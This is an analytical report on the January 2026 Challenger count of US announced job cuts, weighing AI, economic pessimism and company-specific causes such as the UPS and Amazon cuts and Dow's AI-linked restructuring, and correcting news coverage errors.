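# AI versus economic pessimism as explanations for the US job cuts of January 2026

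## What did the Challenger report count in January 2026?

The Challenger report is a monthly count of the job cuts that US-based employers announce. Its publisher, Challenger, Gray & Christmas, is a Chicago outplacement firm, which companies hire to help the people they lay off find new work. The January 2026 edition, *Job Cuts Surge in January; Highest January Total Since 2009* (Challenger, Gray & Christmas, 2026), came out on 5 February and counted 108,435 announced cuts, the most for any January since 2009. Commentators soon disagreed about the cause.

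There were three explanations for the January job cuts. One was that companies were handing work to AI, or cutting staff to pay for it. Another came from Andy Challenger, the firm's chief revenue officer, who took the total as a sign that employers were "less-than-optimistic about the outlook for 2026" and had planned accordingly. The third was seasonal. CBS News noted in *Layoffs jumped in January as companies pull back on hiring* that layoffs often rise in January, when companies adjust their payrolls to the new year's financial targets. All three can be true of the same employer, since a pessimistic company might well choose January for its cuts and mention AI when it announces them. Any attempt to tell the explanations apart has to take into account that the firm counted planned cuts.

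### How the firm counts

Fox Business' *Challenger Thrives in Challenging Economy* describes how the series began. The firm, which says it is the oldest in its trade, had tracked layoff announcements for years because layoffs brought it business. When Sears announced 50,000 job cuts and IBM was about to make the first layoffs in its history, reporters wanted figures that nobody else had, so they called Challenger. The firm's record, which had been something like a list of potential customers, became an economic indicator, and its published totals now go back to 1989. Challenger still sells services to companies that are cutting staff and benefits from the headlines, but that is not evidence that its figures are wrong.

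Challenger, Gray & Christmas calculates its total by adding up the cuts in individual job-cut plans. For October 2025, it found nearly 450 plans totaling 153,074 cuts, or about 340 per plan (*Challenger Report October 2025*, 2025). This average doesn't show how much the plans vary in size, and a few very large ones can account for much of a month's total.

It is less clear where Challenger finds the plans it counts. CME Group's *US: Challenger Job-Cut Report*, a definition for traders, says the count comes from state labor departments' mass-layoff data, while Challenger's own notes refer to what employers state in their announcements. These could both be right, since Challenger's staff probably read the notices that employers file with the states as well as press releases and earnings calls, but the January report has no methods section to confirm this. In two short notes under the summary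 table, Challenger warns that some of the reductions are workers who will take early retirement or another inducement to leave, and explains that it lists cuts by the place of the layoff or by the company's headquarters, depending on the announcement.

Because of the headquarters rule, the state figures are a poor guide to where people would lose work. Georgia led all states in January with 31,415 cuts, against 267 a year earlier. The obvious reason is the delivery company UPS, which planned to cut up to 30,000 jobs and has its head office in Atlanta, although its drivers and sorters work all over the country. Washington State, home of Amazon, came third with 19,526. "US-based" also describes the employers, not the jobs, and the report has no rule on how to treat jobs that those employers cut abroad.

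CME Group lists further limits. The count mixes cuts due next month with cuts due years away, and layoffs with attrition, which means leaving posts empty when people go. It misses jobs that a company eliminates in small batches over a long period. It also has no seasonal adjustment, which would remove rises and falls that recur at the same time every year. CME Group must be wrong, though, that the report is basically a rehash of the weekly figures on unemployment claims, since a worker whose job is due to go in the autumn has nothing to claim in January. Challenger also doesn't revise past months, if the reference entry O'Reilly's *Corporate Layoff Announcements* still holds, so a plan that an employer later shrinks or abandons would stay in the total at its original size.

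An announced job cut is a job that an employer says it plans to eliminate, whether or not anyone is ever dismissed, while a layoff is a person losing a job. Haver Analytics' *Challenger Layoffs Highest Since 2002* (2009), published during the Great Recession, noted that employers achieve many announced cuts through attrition or early retirement, and that some cuts never happen. EconoFact's *Were announced layoffs in October 2025 the highest for any October* (2025) gave a similar caution about a later record. Announced cuts can also take many years to carry out. Blumenfeld's *Challenger Report* (2026), on the November 2026 figures, lists only one company plan under that month's unusually high consumer-products total, which is Procter & Gamble's plan to cut its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030.

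News coverage often reports planned job cuts as jobs already lost. Michigan Public's *Michigan lost more jobs in January than every state but one* (2026) reported that the state had lost 19,714 jobs that month. The figure counts planned cuts that employers announced in January where either the company's head office or the layoffs were in Michigan.

### The January figures

Employers announced 108,435 job cuts in January 2026, 118% more than in January 2025 (49,795) and 205% more than in December (35,553). This was the highest January total since 2009, when employers announced 241,749 cuts in the month. The increase from December looks large partly because December had the lowest total of 2025. January's total was still far below that of October 2025.

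Most of the cuts came from a handful of industries.

| Industry | January 2025 | December 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Transportation | 1,412 | 3,078 | 31,243 |
| Technology | 7,488 | 909 | 22,291 |
| Health care and health products | 2,876 | 1,768 | 17,107 |
| Chemical | 1,724 | 487 | 4,701 |
| The other 26 industries | 36,295 | 29,311 | 33,093 |
| Total | 49,795 | 35,553 | 108,435 |

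Transportation, technology, health care and chemicals accounted for slightly more than the whole year-on-year increase in announced cuts. Employers in all other industries announced about 9% fewer cuts than in January 2025. Any explanation based on a change of mood across the economy has to account for this difference. *Last month was the worst January for job cut announcements since 2009* (ABC 17 News, 2026) incorrectly says that the cuts were limited to five industries. Challenger publishes a short list of the top five, but its full table shows January cuts in 29 of the 30 industries it tracks.

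Within the leading industries, a few companies accounted for most of the cuts. UPS planned to cut up to 30,000 jobs during 2026 as it wound down its delivery business with Amazon. Amazon announced 16,000 cuts, which Andy Challenger attributed mainly to overhiring and the removal of management layers. Together, the two companies made up 42% of all the cuts in the report that month. The chemical maker Dow, which cited a shift to AI and automation, accounted for most of its industry's total. The image-sharing company Pinterest made a smaller cut that it also attributed partly to AI.

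The firm also counts hiring plans. Employers announced 5,306 planned hires in January 2026, down 13% from 6,089 a year earlier and 49% from 10,496 in December. This was the lowest January total since the count began in 2009, but only 70 below the previous low of 5,376, which was in January 2024 according to the firm's monthly table (its text gives 2023). January hiring plans were also low in 2024 and 2025, after totaling 77,630 in January 2022 and 32,764 in January 2023.

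The January hiring figure is consistent with caution among employers, but it is a weak measure of hiring because few employers announce ordinary recruitment. A few large announcements can therefore change the total substantially. Of the 507,647 hires that the firm recorded for all of 2025, about 400,000 came in September and October. Insurance accounted for 2,500 of the 5,306 recorded in January 2026, and one more large announcement would have kept the month from setting a record.

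### The stated reasons

For each cut the firm records a stated reason, a category that it chooses on the basis of what the employer said.

| Stated reason | Announced cuts | Share of total |
|---|---:|---:|
| Contract Loss | 30,784 | 28.4% |
| Market/Economic Conditions | 28,392 | 26.2% |
| Restructuring | 20,044 | 18.5% |
| Closing (of a store, unit or department) | 12,738 | 11.7% |
| Artificial Intelligence | 7,624 | 7.0% |
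| All others | 8,853 | 8.2% |
| Total | 108,435 | 100% |

The largest of the remaining categories were Cost-Cutting, with 3,832, and Demand Downturn, with 2,172. Tariffs came to only 294.

The categories add up exactly to the month's total, so each job is counted under only one reason. But employers often give several reasons for a cut, such as weak sales, a reorganization and new software. Challenger then has to pick one or divide the cut in some way that it does not disclose. Several of the labels also overlap. A company could honestly describe the same decision as Restructuring or Cost-Cutting.

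The list of reasons also changes with events. COVID-19 and the expiry of the tax credit for electric vehicles each have their own line. Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report December 2025* (2026) lists DOGE Actions as the leading reason for 2025, with 293,753 cuts. DOGE was the Trump administration's cost-cutting drive, and the category covers federal workers and contractors.

Challenger added artificial intelligence to its list of reasons for job cuts in 2023. Bloomberg Law's *Job Cuts From AI Are Just Beginning, Challenger Report Suggests* (2023) reported the new category on 1 June, with 3,900 cuts for May. All of them were in the technology industry, according to a CNN article that the firm reproduced alongside its *May 2023 Layoffs Jump on Tech, Retail, Auto* (2023). Fortune's *How many workers laid off because of AI* (2024) explained that the category covers both jobs whose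 tasks the technology has replaced and jobs that a company cuts, without automating them, to free money for hiring people with AI experience.

The direction of error in the AI figure may have changed. In early 2024 Andy Challenger told Fortune that the count was "certainly undercounting" the true number, because any company that mentioned AI got weeks of bad headlines and most preferred to go unnoticed. Two years later, commenting on the January 2026 figures, he said that "the market appears to be rewarding companies that mention it." If he was right both times, employers' incentive changed from hiding AI's part in their cuts to exaggerating it. Blaming AI for cuts made for financial or other reasons is called AI washing. A rising count could then reflect more replacement of workers, more willingness to talk about it, or both. Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026)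 notes that the count reflects what employers say and does not independently measure what drove a cut.

The monthly AI figure is also volatile, rising from 142 in December 2025 to 7,624 in January. The 2025 total was 54,836, or 4.5% of all announced cuts, but the firm placed another 20,219 under a separate heading, "Technological Update (possibly AI)". Including those would have raised the year's AI count by more than a third. The firm listed no cuts under that heading in January 2026, so the 7% figure does not have this ambiguity.

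The firm does not publish the reason it assigns to each company, so any match is an inference. If it assigns each announcement to a single reason, size settles some cases. UPS's 30,000 cuts can only belong to Contract Loss, because no other category is big enough. Amazon's 16,000 are too many for Artificial Intelligence or Closing, and there is too little room left in Contract Loss after UPS. They must therefore belong to Restructuring or Market/Economic Conditions, and Restructuring seems more likely because the firm describes Amazon as "restructuring" its management layers. Dow's cuts very probably belong to Artificial Intelligence, where they would make up more than half of the total. This method does not work for smaller announcements.

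Michigan shows how uncertain the rest is. Even if every chemical cut (4,701) and automotive cut (2,635) in the country were in Michigan, more than 12,000 of the state's 19,714 cuts would still have no identified employer. In January, Trinity Health, a hospital system based in Livonia, Michigan, cut 10.5% of the positions in its revenue cycle department, which handles billing and payment. It declined to say how many people that was, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Trinity Health cuts revenue cycle workforce by 10.5%*. Healthcare Dive puts Trinity's total workforce at 133,000, and 10.5% of that total, rather than of the department, would be about 14,000.

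The percentage applies to only one department. Applying it to the whole workforce would give a number that fills the gap in Michigan and accounts for most of the 17,107 cuts in health care, but the true number must be much smaller. In Iowa, the change affected a little over 140 workers, according to The Gazette's *MercyOne hospital in Mason City laying off 34 employees* (2026). The month's other hospital layoffs don't obviously make up the difference. The list in Becker's ASC Review's *7 hospital, health system layoffs in January* includes one of 31 positions and another of 26 employees.

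This rests only on arithmetic and could be a coincidence. The firm doesn't name the employers in its health care total, which may include a large layoff plan that drew little notice. But the possibility matters for the argument about causes, because cuts by a hospital group that complains of low reimbursement would most naturally go under Market/Economic Conditions, and 14,000 cuts would be half of that category.

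Even if every job cut were matched perfectly to a reason, the reasons would not correspond to the three explanations. Losing a contract, for example, fits neither AI nor pessimism about the economy. Seasonal trimming has no category, because no company gives the time of year as its reason for cutting jobs.

### The official measures

The official jobs report, which most people would have checked Challenger's figures against, was not yet out when Challenger published its report. A short government shutdown had delayed the official report from that Friday to the following Wednesday, and Quartz noted in *January's layoff worst since 2009* that the delay drew more of investors' attention to Challenger. The official measures each count something different, and none counts planned job cuts the way Challenger does.

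The source most similar to the Challenger report is the WARN notice. The Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification Act generally requires employers with 100 or more workers to give 60 days' written notice of a plant closing or mass layoff. These notices are available earlier than most data, and they are closer to actual dismissals than press releases are because they concern particular sites and dates. They mostly exclude smaller employers and smaller layoffs.

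Initial jobless claims are new applications for unemployment benefits, which the Labor Department reports every week. Goldman Sachs' *There are growing signs of weakness in the US job market* rates them as less noisy and more representative than announcements or WARN notices, but notes that they may lag behind both. People file claims after losing a job, which may be months after the announcement.

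The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) runs the Job Openings and Labor Turnover Survey (JOLTS), a monthly sample survey that asks employers about openings, hires, quits and layoffs. Its count of layoffs and discharges covers everyone whose employer ended their job during the month, including people fired for cause and seasonal workers whose season is over. Unlike Challenger's count, it picks up small layoffs, such as an employer letting two people go, but it leaves out early retirements that Challenger counts as cuts, because JOLTS puts those in a different category. The monthly rate is low and steady, and had stayed between 1.0% and 1.1% for eight months up to the middle of 2025, according to FXStreet's *Waiting for the other shoe to drop* (2025).

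Payroll employment, also from the BLS, is the number of jobs on the payrolls of employers outside farming. Its monthly change, which news reports call "jobs added" or "jobs lost", is hires minus all departures, including voluntary ones. Payroll employment can therefore fall without an increase in layoffs if companies stop hiring. The first estimates come from a sample, and the BLS corrects them once a year, in the benchmark revision, against near-complete counts from unemployment insurance tax records.

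Announcements do have some connection with these measures. Haver Analytics found an inverse correlation of 67% between announced cuts and the change in payroll employment, both taken over three months, for the ten years to early 2009. The economist Menzie Chinn ran a stricter test in Econbrowser's *Layoff Announcements* (2026), written in response to the January figures. He seasonally adjusted the Challenger series, left out the pandemic, and tested whether adding past announcements improves a forecast of JOLTS layoffs based on past layoffs alone (a Granger causality test). On quarterly data it did, at the 1% significance level, and Chinn concluded that layoffs should rise going into 2026. However, his data stopped before January, and a relationship between quarterly totals over many years is a weak guide to a single month in which two companies made up 42% of the count.

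## How did news outlets and commentators explain the cuts?

Most of the coverage on 5 February drew on the same press release. Much of it, including reports by CNBC, Reuters, CNN and CBS News, quoted Andy Challenger's remark that employers seemed pessimistic about 2026, having set most of their plans for the January cuts at the end of 2025. *Challenger jobs report and claims data* (Boockvar, 2026), a post in an investment newsletter on Substack, opened with the same remark, then passed on the firm's comments about UPS, Amazon, hospital costs and AI. The explanation based on pessimism therefore appeared in many places, but usually as Challenger's inference.

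### Pessimism about 2026

CNBC's article mattered more than most because other outlets based stories on it. Raw Story's *January layoffs highest since Great Recession* quotes CNBC's remark that some prominent announcements had "boosted fears of wider damage in the labor market", with Amazon, UPS and Dow as examples. CNBC also cautioned that Challenger's data are volatile and noted that official figures showed little sign of more layoffs. Newser's *January Layoffs Surge to Highest Level Since 2009* (2026) repeats the point about official figures. Neither outlet took anything about AI from CNBC, and Newser credits its only mention of AI to Reuters.

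CNBC's three examples fit the quotation about the outlook poorly, because none of those companies' cuts was attributed to a gloomy forecast for 2026.

Wallace's CNN article, *The job market was already 'slim pickings'*, reported that job openings had fallen to 6.54 million at the end of December, the lowest level since September 2020. Elizabeth Renter, an economist at the personal finance company NerdWallet, said the fall could indicate that employers were uncertain about the new year. Heather Long, an economist at Navy Federal Credit Union, thought that tariffs and immigration policy had held back hiring plans, and that companies had instead put their money into trying out technologies such as AI.

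This is better evidence of caution than a repeated quotation, but both economists were explaining weak hiring, and a company that fears a bad year can stop hiring without dismissing anyone. Long's account also makes pessimism and AI hard to separate, because in it the same nervous employers limit staff and spend on software.

Some of the coverage was more optimistic about the economy. Andrew Stettner of the National Employment Law Project, a nonprofit, told CBS News that the layoffs were not a sign of broader economic malaise, since construction was booming to meet the demand for data centers. Michigan Public cited an NPR report that economists did not expect a recession in 2026. Neither point refutes Andy Challenger, whose claim was about what employers expected, because employers can be more pessimistic than economists and can be wrong.

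### Amazon and UPS

Allwork.Space's *U.S. Layoffs Spiked 205% In January, Highest Since 2009* (2026), a republished Reuters report, links the surge first to losses of contracts and then to "an uncertain economic environment", the same order as in Challenger's table of reasons. But "loss" is a misleading word for what happened at UPS, which, according to the same article, was reducing its Amazon deliveries as part of a shift toward more profitable business. Almost all the cuts in the table's largest category therefore came from one company's decision to drop less profitable work.

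Semafor's *US layoffs in January hit highest monthly record since 2009* (2026) went further, attributing more than 40% of the cuts directly or indirectly to Amazon. The Glittering Eye's blog post *There Can Be Only One* criticized a Quartz article for offering little insight and made a similar point, that two companies accounted for about half of the announced layoffs. Their actual share was 42%. Transport Topics' *Companies Announce Most Job Cuts for Any January Since 2009* also counted Dow's roughly 4,500 cuts and correctly put the three companies' share at almost half.

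Of the explanations that circulated in February, the one attributing the high January total to cuts at UPS and Amazon needs the least guesswork, because the companies announced the numbers themselves. But without those cuts, the total would still have been about 62,000, a quarter more than the full total for January 2025. The announced numbers also don't explain why Amazon cut 16,000 jobs.

### Futurism's case against the AI explanation

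Futurism, a technology news site, used CNBC's story to argue that although many executives had been quick to blame AI for the layoffs, the real reason might simply be that companies "just aren't optimistic" about where the economy is going.

Futurism took the figures and the quotation about the outlook from CNBC. It took from the New York Times the news that Google's parent company, Alphabet, would raise its capital spending on AI from $90 billion in 2025 to as much as $185 billion. Its case for AI washing came from the market research firm Forrester, which said that many companies announcing AI layoffs had no mature AI applications ready to do the work. Futurism gave no source for its claim about executives and named none who had blamed AI for a January cut, although it could have used Dow and Pinterest as examples.

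Futurism also left out the 7% figure. It would have supported the article's conclusion, since employers gave other reasons for the great majority of the cuts, but undermined the opening claim that executives were blaming AI on a large scale.

The larger problem is that Forrester's account of AI washing does not imply pessimism. Forrester described it as a cover for "financially motivated" cuts, and a company can have a financial motive without expecting a bad year. It may want higher margins, or it may need cash for data centers. Alphabet's plan to double its investment also counts against Futurism's explanation, because it does not suggest pessimism. Stettner told CBS News that companies were investing in AI, but that knowing it could replace workers was not why they were cutting jobs. If the savings from layoffs pay for that investment, AI is a cause of the cuts even where it has not replaced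 any workers.

Futurism misread Forrester when it quoted the firm on the costs of "over-automating roles" to support its suggestion that some companies' financial troubles might come from earlier AI washing. Over-automating means handing too much work to machines, whereas a company that engages in AI washing may have automated nothing. Futurism also used only half of Forrester's message. In the title of its announcement, Forrester first predicts that "AI-Led Job Disruption Will Escalate" and then calls fears of a job apocalypse overstated.

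The Job Hopper's *Is AI Really to Blame for All These Layoffs?*, an unsigned post in a Substack newsletter for job seekers, made the case more fully. It relayed the New York Times' idea of "anticipatory layoffs", in which companies cut staff to free capital for AI. Peter Cappelli, a professor at the Wharton School, had told the Times that companies were announcing cuts because of AI they expected to introduce, and that "it hasn't happened yet". Molly Kinder of the Brookings Institution suggested that a struggling company might talk about AI because investors would rather hear about it than hear that "the business is ailing."

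Kinder gives a reason for a pessimistic company to hide its pessimism, which Futurism doesn't. The newsletter's own list of other causes is less convincing. It includes pandemic overhiring, tariffs, interest rates, cuts to government jobs and a change in the tax treatment of research spending, but doesn't connect any of them to a company that cut jobs in January. According to the newsletter itself, Congress had already repealed most of the tax change.

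### How large was AI's share?

The financial news site Benzinga took the opposite view, describing AI as "killing jobs" in a headline. The strongest support for this in Challenger's figures is the jump in AI-attributed cuts between December and January, but employers gave other reasons for 93% of January's cuts.

Menzie Chinn made this objection in a second post on Econbrowser, which compared AI's share of the cuts in January with its share in 2025. Chinn deliberately leaned toward a high 2025 figure for AI by adding every cut under "Technological Update (possibly AI)", but still reached only 6.2%. DOGE Actions, by comparison, accounted for 24.4%. Even so, Chinn thought AI's effect on the labor market was probably only beginning.

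The calculation is correct, but the shares depend heavily on which other cuts are in the total. DOGE cuts inflated the 2025 total and UPS cuts inflated January's, so excluding them changes the comparison.

| Period and method | AI cuts | All cuts | AI share |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 2025, as published | 54,836 | 1,206,374 | 4.5% |
| 2025, with Technological Update | 75,055 | 1,206,374 | 6.2% |
| 2025, without DOGE Actions | 54,836 | 912,621 | 6.0% |
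| 2025, with Technological Update, without DOGE Actions | 75,055 | 912,621 | 8.2% |
| January 2026, as published | 7,624 | 108,435 | 7.0% |
| January 2026, without UPS | 7,624 | 78,435 | 9.7% |

AI's share of the cuts is below 10% in every version, which supports Chinn. It is less clear whether that share rose in January, because the published 7.0% is higher than three of the 2025 figures and lower than the fourth.

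Several outlets reported the share of cuts that employers attributed to AI as the share that AI caused. Michigan Public wrote that AI "was responsible for" 7% of the cuts, and The Job Hopper wrote that 7% were "due to AI". Others disputed the number, some arguing that it was too high and some that it was too low. Semafor reported that David Sacks, the White House's technology adviser, thought the self-reported figure was probably too high. Sacks spoke for an administration that favored rapid AI development, so he had an interest in a low number, but employers may indeed have exaggerated AI's role.

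The writer David Shapiro argued that Challenger's figure was far too low, and estimated that 200,000 to 300,000 jobs were lost to AI in 2025, several times as many. Shapiro's theory is that employers keep quiet about AI because admitting to it would invite congressional hearings. One of Shapiro's two methods takes the number of layoffs in 2025 above the 2017 to 2019 average, subtracts those that DOGE, tariffs and high interest rates can explain, and attributes the remaining 150,000 to 230,000 to AI.

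vishalblog, in *AI Automation and the Labor Market 2025-2026*, a Substack post under that handle, rejects this reasoning: a layoff without a clear explanation is not an AI layoff by default. Challenger's own tables bear the criticism out. The excess over 2017 to 2019 is about 690,000 cuts, and the two DOGE categories and tariffs account for about 323,000 of them. Most of the other 367,000 fall under ordinary headings such as closings, restructuring and economic conditions. There is no heading for interest rates, so anyone using this method has to guess how many cuts to assign to them, and the figure for AI is whatever the guess leaves over.

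The same post is weaker on AI washing, the practice of blaming AI for cuts made for other reasons. The blogger says companies rarely or never do this. The evidence is that employers readily give other reasons for their cuts, as UPS and Amazon did in January. But the reasons given for 93% of cuts don't show whether employers were honest about the 7% they blamed on AI. The post is more persuasive about Amazon. The company called its January cuts a restructuring, but the blogger thinks it made them partly because a flatter organization could make better use of improving AI. If so, the AI category misses some of AI's influence even when employers are candid.

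The Next Web's *The people we left behind* (2026) said that almost every layoff announcement seemed to mention AI, but blamed the cuts on financial pressure, slower markets and pandemic-era hiring. Challenger's figures don't fit that impression of the announcements, though they count jobs, and AI could come up in many small announcements that add up to few jobs. Two of the essay's examples of cuts that had little to do with AI were at European companies, the chip-equipment maker ASML and the telecoms company Ericsson, so they are weak evidence about American employers in January.

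### Layoffs in a growing economy

Mohamed El-Erian, an economist at the Wharton School, called the report's data "sobering" in a social media post that Raw Story and the progressive news site Common Dreams quoted. He noted that the layoffs were coming while GDP was growing at about 4%, and described this as an accelerating "decoupling of employment from economic growth".

El-Erian did not name a cause, and the pattern fits several. AI could produce it if companies needed fewer workers for the same output, and so could companies correcting earlier overhiring. Pessimism also fits, because GDP figures measure past output and January's plans were for the year ahead.

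One month of announcements is weak evidence for decoupling, especially when two companies made up so much of the total. Wallace reported that job growth in 2025 was the weakest outside a recession since 2003. This is better evidence because it covers the whole labor market over a year, but it points to weak hiring at least as much as to layoffs.

In *'AI-washing' and 'forever layoffs'*, Zillman (2026) asked why companies kept cutting jobs even as profits rose, and observed that AI was far from delivering the promised productivity gains in many industries. Orlando Bravo, a technology investor, said in an interview cited by Semafor that chief executives were using AI as "cover" for layoffs meant to raise margins, and that the real losses from AI were still to come. Jeff Shulman, a professor at the University of Washington, told NPR that layoffs seemed to be lifting stock prices, so companies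 saw "no reason to stop" (quoted in The Job Hopper).

On this view, companies cut jobs to raise their profit margins, not because they were replacing workers with AI or bracing for a bad year. This doesn't easily explain the timing, since companies want higher margins every month but announced far fewer cuts in December. Shulman's herding effect could explain part of a sudden rise, if companies copy each other, but nobody in this coverage tested it.

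Critics of President Trump blamed government policy. Common Dreams quoted Representative Mark Pocan, a Democrat from Wisconsin, who wrote "So much for the 'Golden Age of America'", and Melanie D'Arrigo of the Campaign for New York Health, who said that corporate tax cuts had created profits but not jobs. Neither connected a policy to a particular layoff. In the table from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, three reasons refer directly to recent federal policy: the expiry of the electric-vehicle tax credit, the downstream effects of DOGE, and tariffs. They account for 2,220 cuts, or 2% of the total. Health care cuts may add to that number, because Challenger cited lower payments from the federal health programs Medicare and Medicaid among the pressures on hospitals.

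### Errors in the coverage

The most consequential mistake was to report planned layoffs as completed ones. Democracy Now! made it in the headline of *U.S. Economy Shed 108,435 Jobs in January, Worst Month Since 2009 Recession* (2026). Semafor wrote that workers had already been fired, and suggested that the balance of low hiring and low firing in the US labor market "appears to have tipped". Wallace, who reported the official figures alongside Challenger's on the same day, concluded that the "low-hire, low-fire" pattern was continuing. Semafor and Wallace disagreed largely because Semafor treated announcements as dismissals.

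Other errors came from misreading the press release or its tables.

| Outlet | What it reported | Challenger's figures |
|---|---|---|
| CBS News | Media was among the five industries with the most cuts | Media ranked 22nd, with 510; finance was fifth, with 3,635 |
| Semafor | January had more cuts than any period since 2009 | October 2025 had 153,074 and March 2025 had 275,240 |
| Semafor | More than 100,000 of the cuts were at Amazon, UPS and Dow | About 50,500, using the companies' own numbers |
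| Quartz | UPS planned 31,243 layoffs | 31,243 was the total for all transportation companies |
| Futurism | Companies reported 5,306 new hires | 5,306 was the number of planned hires |

CBS News probably took its list from the text of the release, which discusses media straight after chemicals and doesn't discuss finance. CBS also described the category Market/Economic Conditions as "stock market and economic conditions", although nothing in the release limits "market" to the stock market. For an employer, the word more naturally means demand for what it sells.

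Semafor's figures are also inconsistent. It put UPS's cuts at 16,000, which was Amazon's number; UPS announced 30,000. Semafor's figure of "more than 40%" for Amazon's direct and indirect share of the total is correct only if UPS's cuts are counted as 30,000. With 16,000 at each company, the share would be 30%.

In a post quoted by Common Dreams, Sara Nelson, the president of a flight attendants' union, wrote that layoffs were up more than 300% since January 2024. Challenger had counted 82,307 cuts in that month, so the increase was 32%. Nelson also called the hiring figure the lowest since the early 2000s, but the hiring series began years later.

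CME Group, in its summary of the report, misprinted the month's total as 108,135 and placed it at the start of 2025.

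## Did the companies that cited AI cut jobs because of AI?

Employers gave AI as the reason for 7,624 of the job cuts announced in January. The claim that AI caused these cuts can mean at least four things. Whether it is true depends on which one is meant, and each would leave different evidence.

| Claim | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| Replacement: AI already does the work | A named system in use before the cuts, and steady output after them |
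| Anticipation: the employer expects AI to do the work | Earlier plans that tie particular jobs to tools the company is still building or introducing |
| Funding: the employer cuts payroll to pay for AI | Budgets that move money from salaries to data centers, software or AI specialists |
| AI washing: the employer names AI to please investors | Another sufficient reason for the cuts, such as falling sales, and little sign of AI in the company's actual plans |

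AI is a real cause of the cuts in cases of replacement, anticipation and funding, because the company would otherwise have kept at least some of the jobs. In cases of AI washing, it would have cut them anyway. A company can also have several motives at once. Its executives may expect AI to do the work of some of the people they dismiss, and also know that investors would rather hear about AI than about weak sales.

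Outsiders rarely see the budgets and internal plans that would settle the question, so most of the evidence is what companies told their employees, investors and regulators.

### Amazon

Amazon did not give AI as the reason for its 16,000 cuts. Many people assumed AI was the reason because of a June 2025 memo to employees from the chief executive, Andy Jassy, which Amazon posted online. Jassy wrote that generative AI would mean fewer people in some jobs and more in others. He said the net effect was hard to know, but he expected AI to "reduce our total corporate workforce" within the next few years. He did not give a number or indicate which jobs would go.

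Amazon then cut 14,000 corporate jobs in October and 16,000 more on 28 January. Jassy described the October round as "not even really AI-driven, not right now at least", according to CRN's *Amazon Layoffs*, and as not really financial either. Jassy said the reason was culture, after several years in which the company had grown too fast. In January the executive Beth Galetti gave employees much the same explanation, writing that Amazon was working to strengthen the company by "reducing layers, increasing ownership, and removing bureaucracy", and did not mention AI (Amazon, 2026). Galetti added that many teams had finished reorganizing in October and that the others had only now done so. The January cuts were therefore the second part of a reorganization already under way in the fall.

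The memo and the later explanations don't strictly contradict each other, since Jassy made a prediction about the next few years and then denied that it had already come true. *Amazon lays off 16,000 employees in major reduction of force* (Nickelsburg, 2026) reports that Jassy repeated the denial at Davos a week before the January cuts. He said there that pandemic over-hiring had produced so many layers that staff held a "pre-meeting for the pre-meeting for the meeting".

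Amazon's statement to the press was more guarded. It said AI was "not the reason behind the vast majority of these reductions", according to the Daily Herald's *Some companies tie AI to layoffs, but the reality is more complicated*. That is consistent with AI being the reason for a minority of the cuts. If that minority were a tenth, it would be 1,600 jobs.

Some independent evidence supports the over-hiring explanation. Amazon's headcount roughly doubled between 2019 and 2024, according to Nickelsburg. Matt McClain, a workforce planner whom Amazon laid off in October, told Nickelsburg that demand for recruiters fell sharply once the company stopped growing so fast. But the total headcount is only a rough guide, because it includes many warehouse workers and the layoffs were in Amazon's offices. CRN puts the corporate staff at about 350,000 in 2025, so the two rounds of layoffs together removed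 around 9% of it.

Andy Challenger reached a similar judgment in the January report from Challenger, Gray & Christmas. He acknowledged Jassy's prediction but thought the cut was "due more to over hiring and reducing layers than to the new technology". He also told Nickelsburg that big technology companies were under "a lot of pressure" to make cuts because of what they had invested, but that it was much less clear whether they were replacing anyone with AI.

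Most analysts also believed that Amazon was cutting jobs to free money for AI investments such as data centers, according to a New York Times article that the Oman Observer reprinted as *Did AI take your job, or was your employer 'AI-Washing'?* (2026). But this explanation rests on heavy spending and layoffs happening at the same time. Amazon was profitable, with $17.4 billion in operating income in the third quarter of 2025, though it may still have wanted to offset a large investment. In her message, Galetti promised continued hiring and investment in "strategic areas", which is consistent with the funding explanation but doesn't establish it.

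The evidence for replacement is weaker. Two senior Amazon employees told Nickelsburg anonymously that managers expected the remaining staff to use AI to make up for lost colleagues. They shared screenshots of a dashboard that tracked how often people used the tools. They expected their usage to count in performance reviews, but Amazon denied that it would. If their account is right, Amazon cut the jobs first and then looked to AI to fill the gap, which is closer to anticipation than to replacement.

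N. Lee Plumb, who led "AI enablement" for an Amazon team and was among the heaviest users of the company's coding tool, also lost his job in January. Plumb told the Daily Herald that a company that was "bloated in the first place" could cut staff, attribute the cuts to AI and have "a value story" for investors. He was describing AI washing, but the description fits Amazon poorly because the company blamed bloat for its cuts and played down the role of AI.

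### Dow

On 29 January Dow (2026) announced Transform to Outperform, a plan to eliminate about 4,500 jobs and add at least $2 billion to operating earnings (before interest, taxes, depreciation and amortization). Dow said it would do this "in part by utilizing AI and automation", and also by simplifying its operating model, streamlining processes and lowering costs. It expected about two thirds of the benefit to come from productivity and one third from growth.

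In its announcement, Dow did not name an AI system or a group of jobs that such a system could do. When Chemical Processing, a trade publication, asked how many of the 4,500 cuts were directly related to AI and how Dow would use the technology, a spokesperson declined to specify. The spokesperson instead talked about "removing complexity, reducing bureaucracy and breaking down silos".

Amazon had given almost the same explanation the day before. Yet Challenger described Amazon's cuts as a restructuring of management and wrote that Dow "cited a shift to implementing artificial intelligence and automation", leaving out the words "in part". A company that mentions AI as one of several means can evidently be counted as having cut jobs because of AI.

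Dow also had other reasons to cut. Its fourth-quarter sales had fallen 9% from a year earlier, to $9.5 billion. It forecast first-quarter revenue below expectations because of weak demand, according to Allwork.Space's *Dow Slashes 13% Of Workforce, Accelerates AI Push Amid Industry Slump* (2026). The chief executive, Jim Fitterling, described the plan as speeding up steps Dow had already taken against a "prolonged trough" in the industry. According to Michigan Public, those steps included about 1,500 job cuts in January 2025, as part of an effort to save $1 billion, and 800 more in July, when Dow decided to close three European plants.

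Dow's plan fits the claim that companies cut jobs in anticipation of AI better than it fits the other claims about AI. Three quarters of the $2 billion is due after 2026, which leaves time to introduce new tools. There is little evidence that Dow cut jobs to pay for AI. It expected one-time costs of $1.1 billion to $1.5 billion, including $600 million to $800 million for severance, and did not say how much of the rest would pay for AI.

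Dow cited AI and disclosed its weak sales on the same day, so it would be unfair to call this AI washing in the full sense. Most likely, a slump in the chemical industry prompted another round of cost-cutting, and Dow's managers hoped AI would help them run the company with fewer people.

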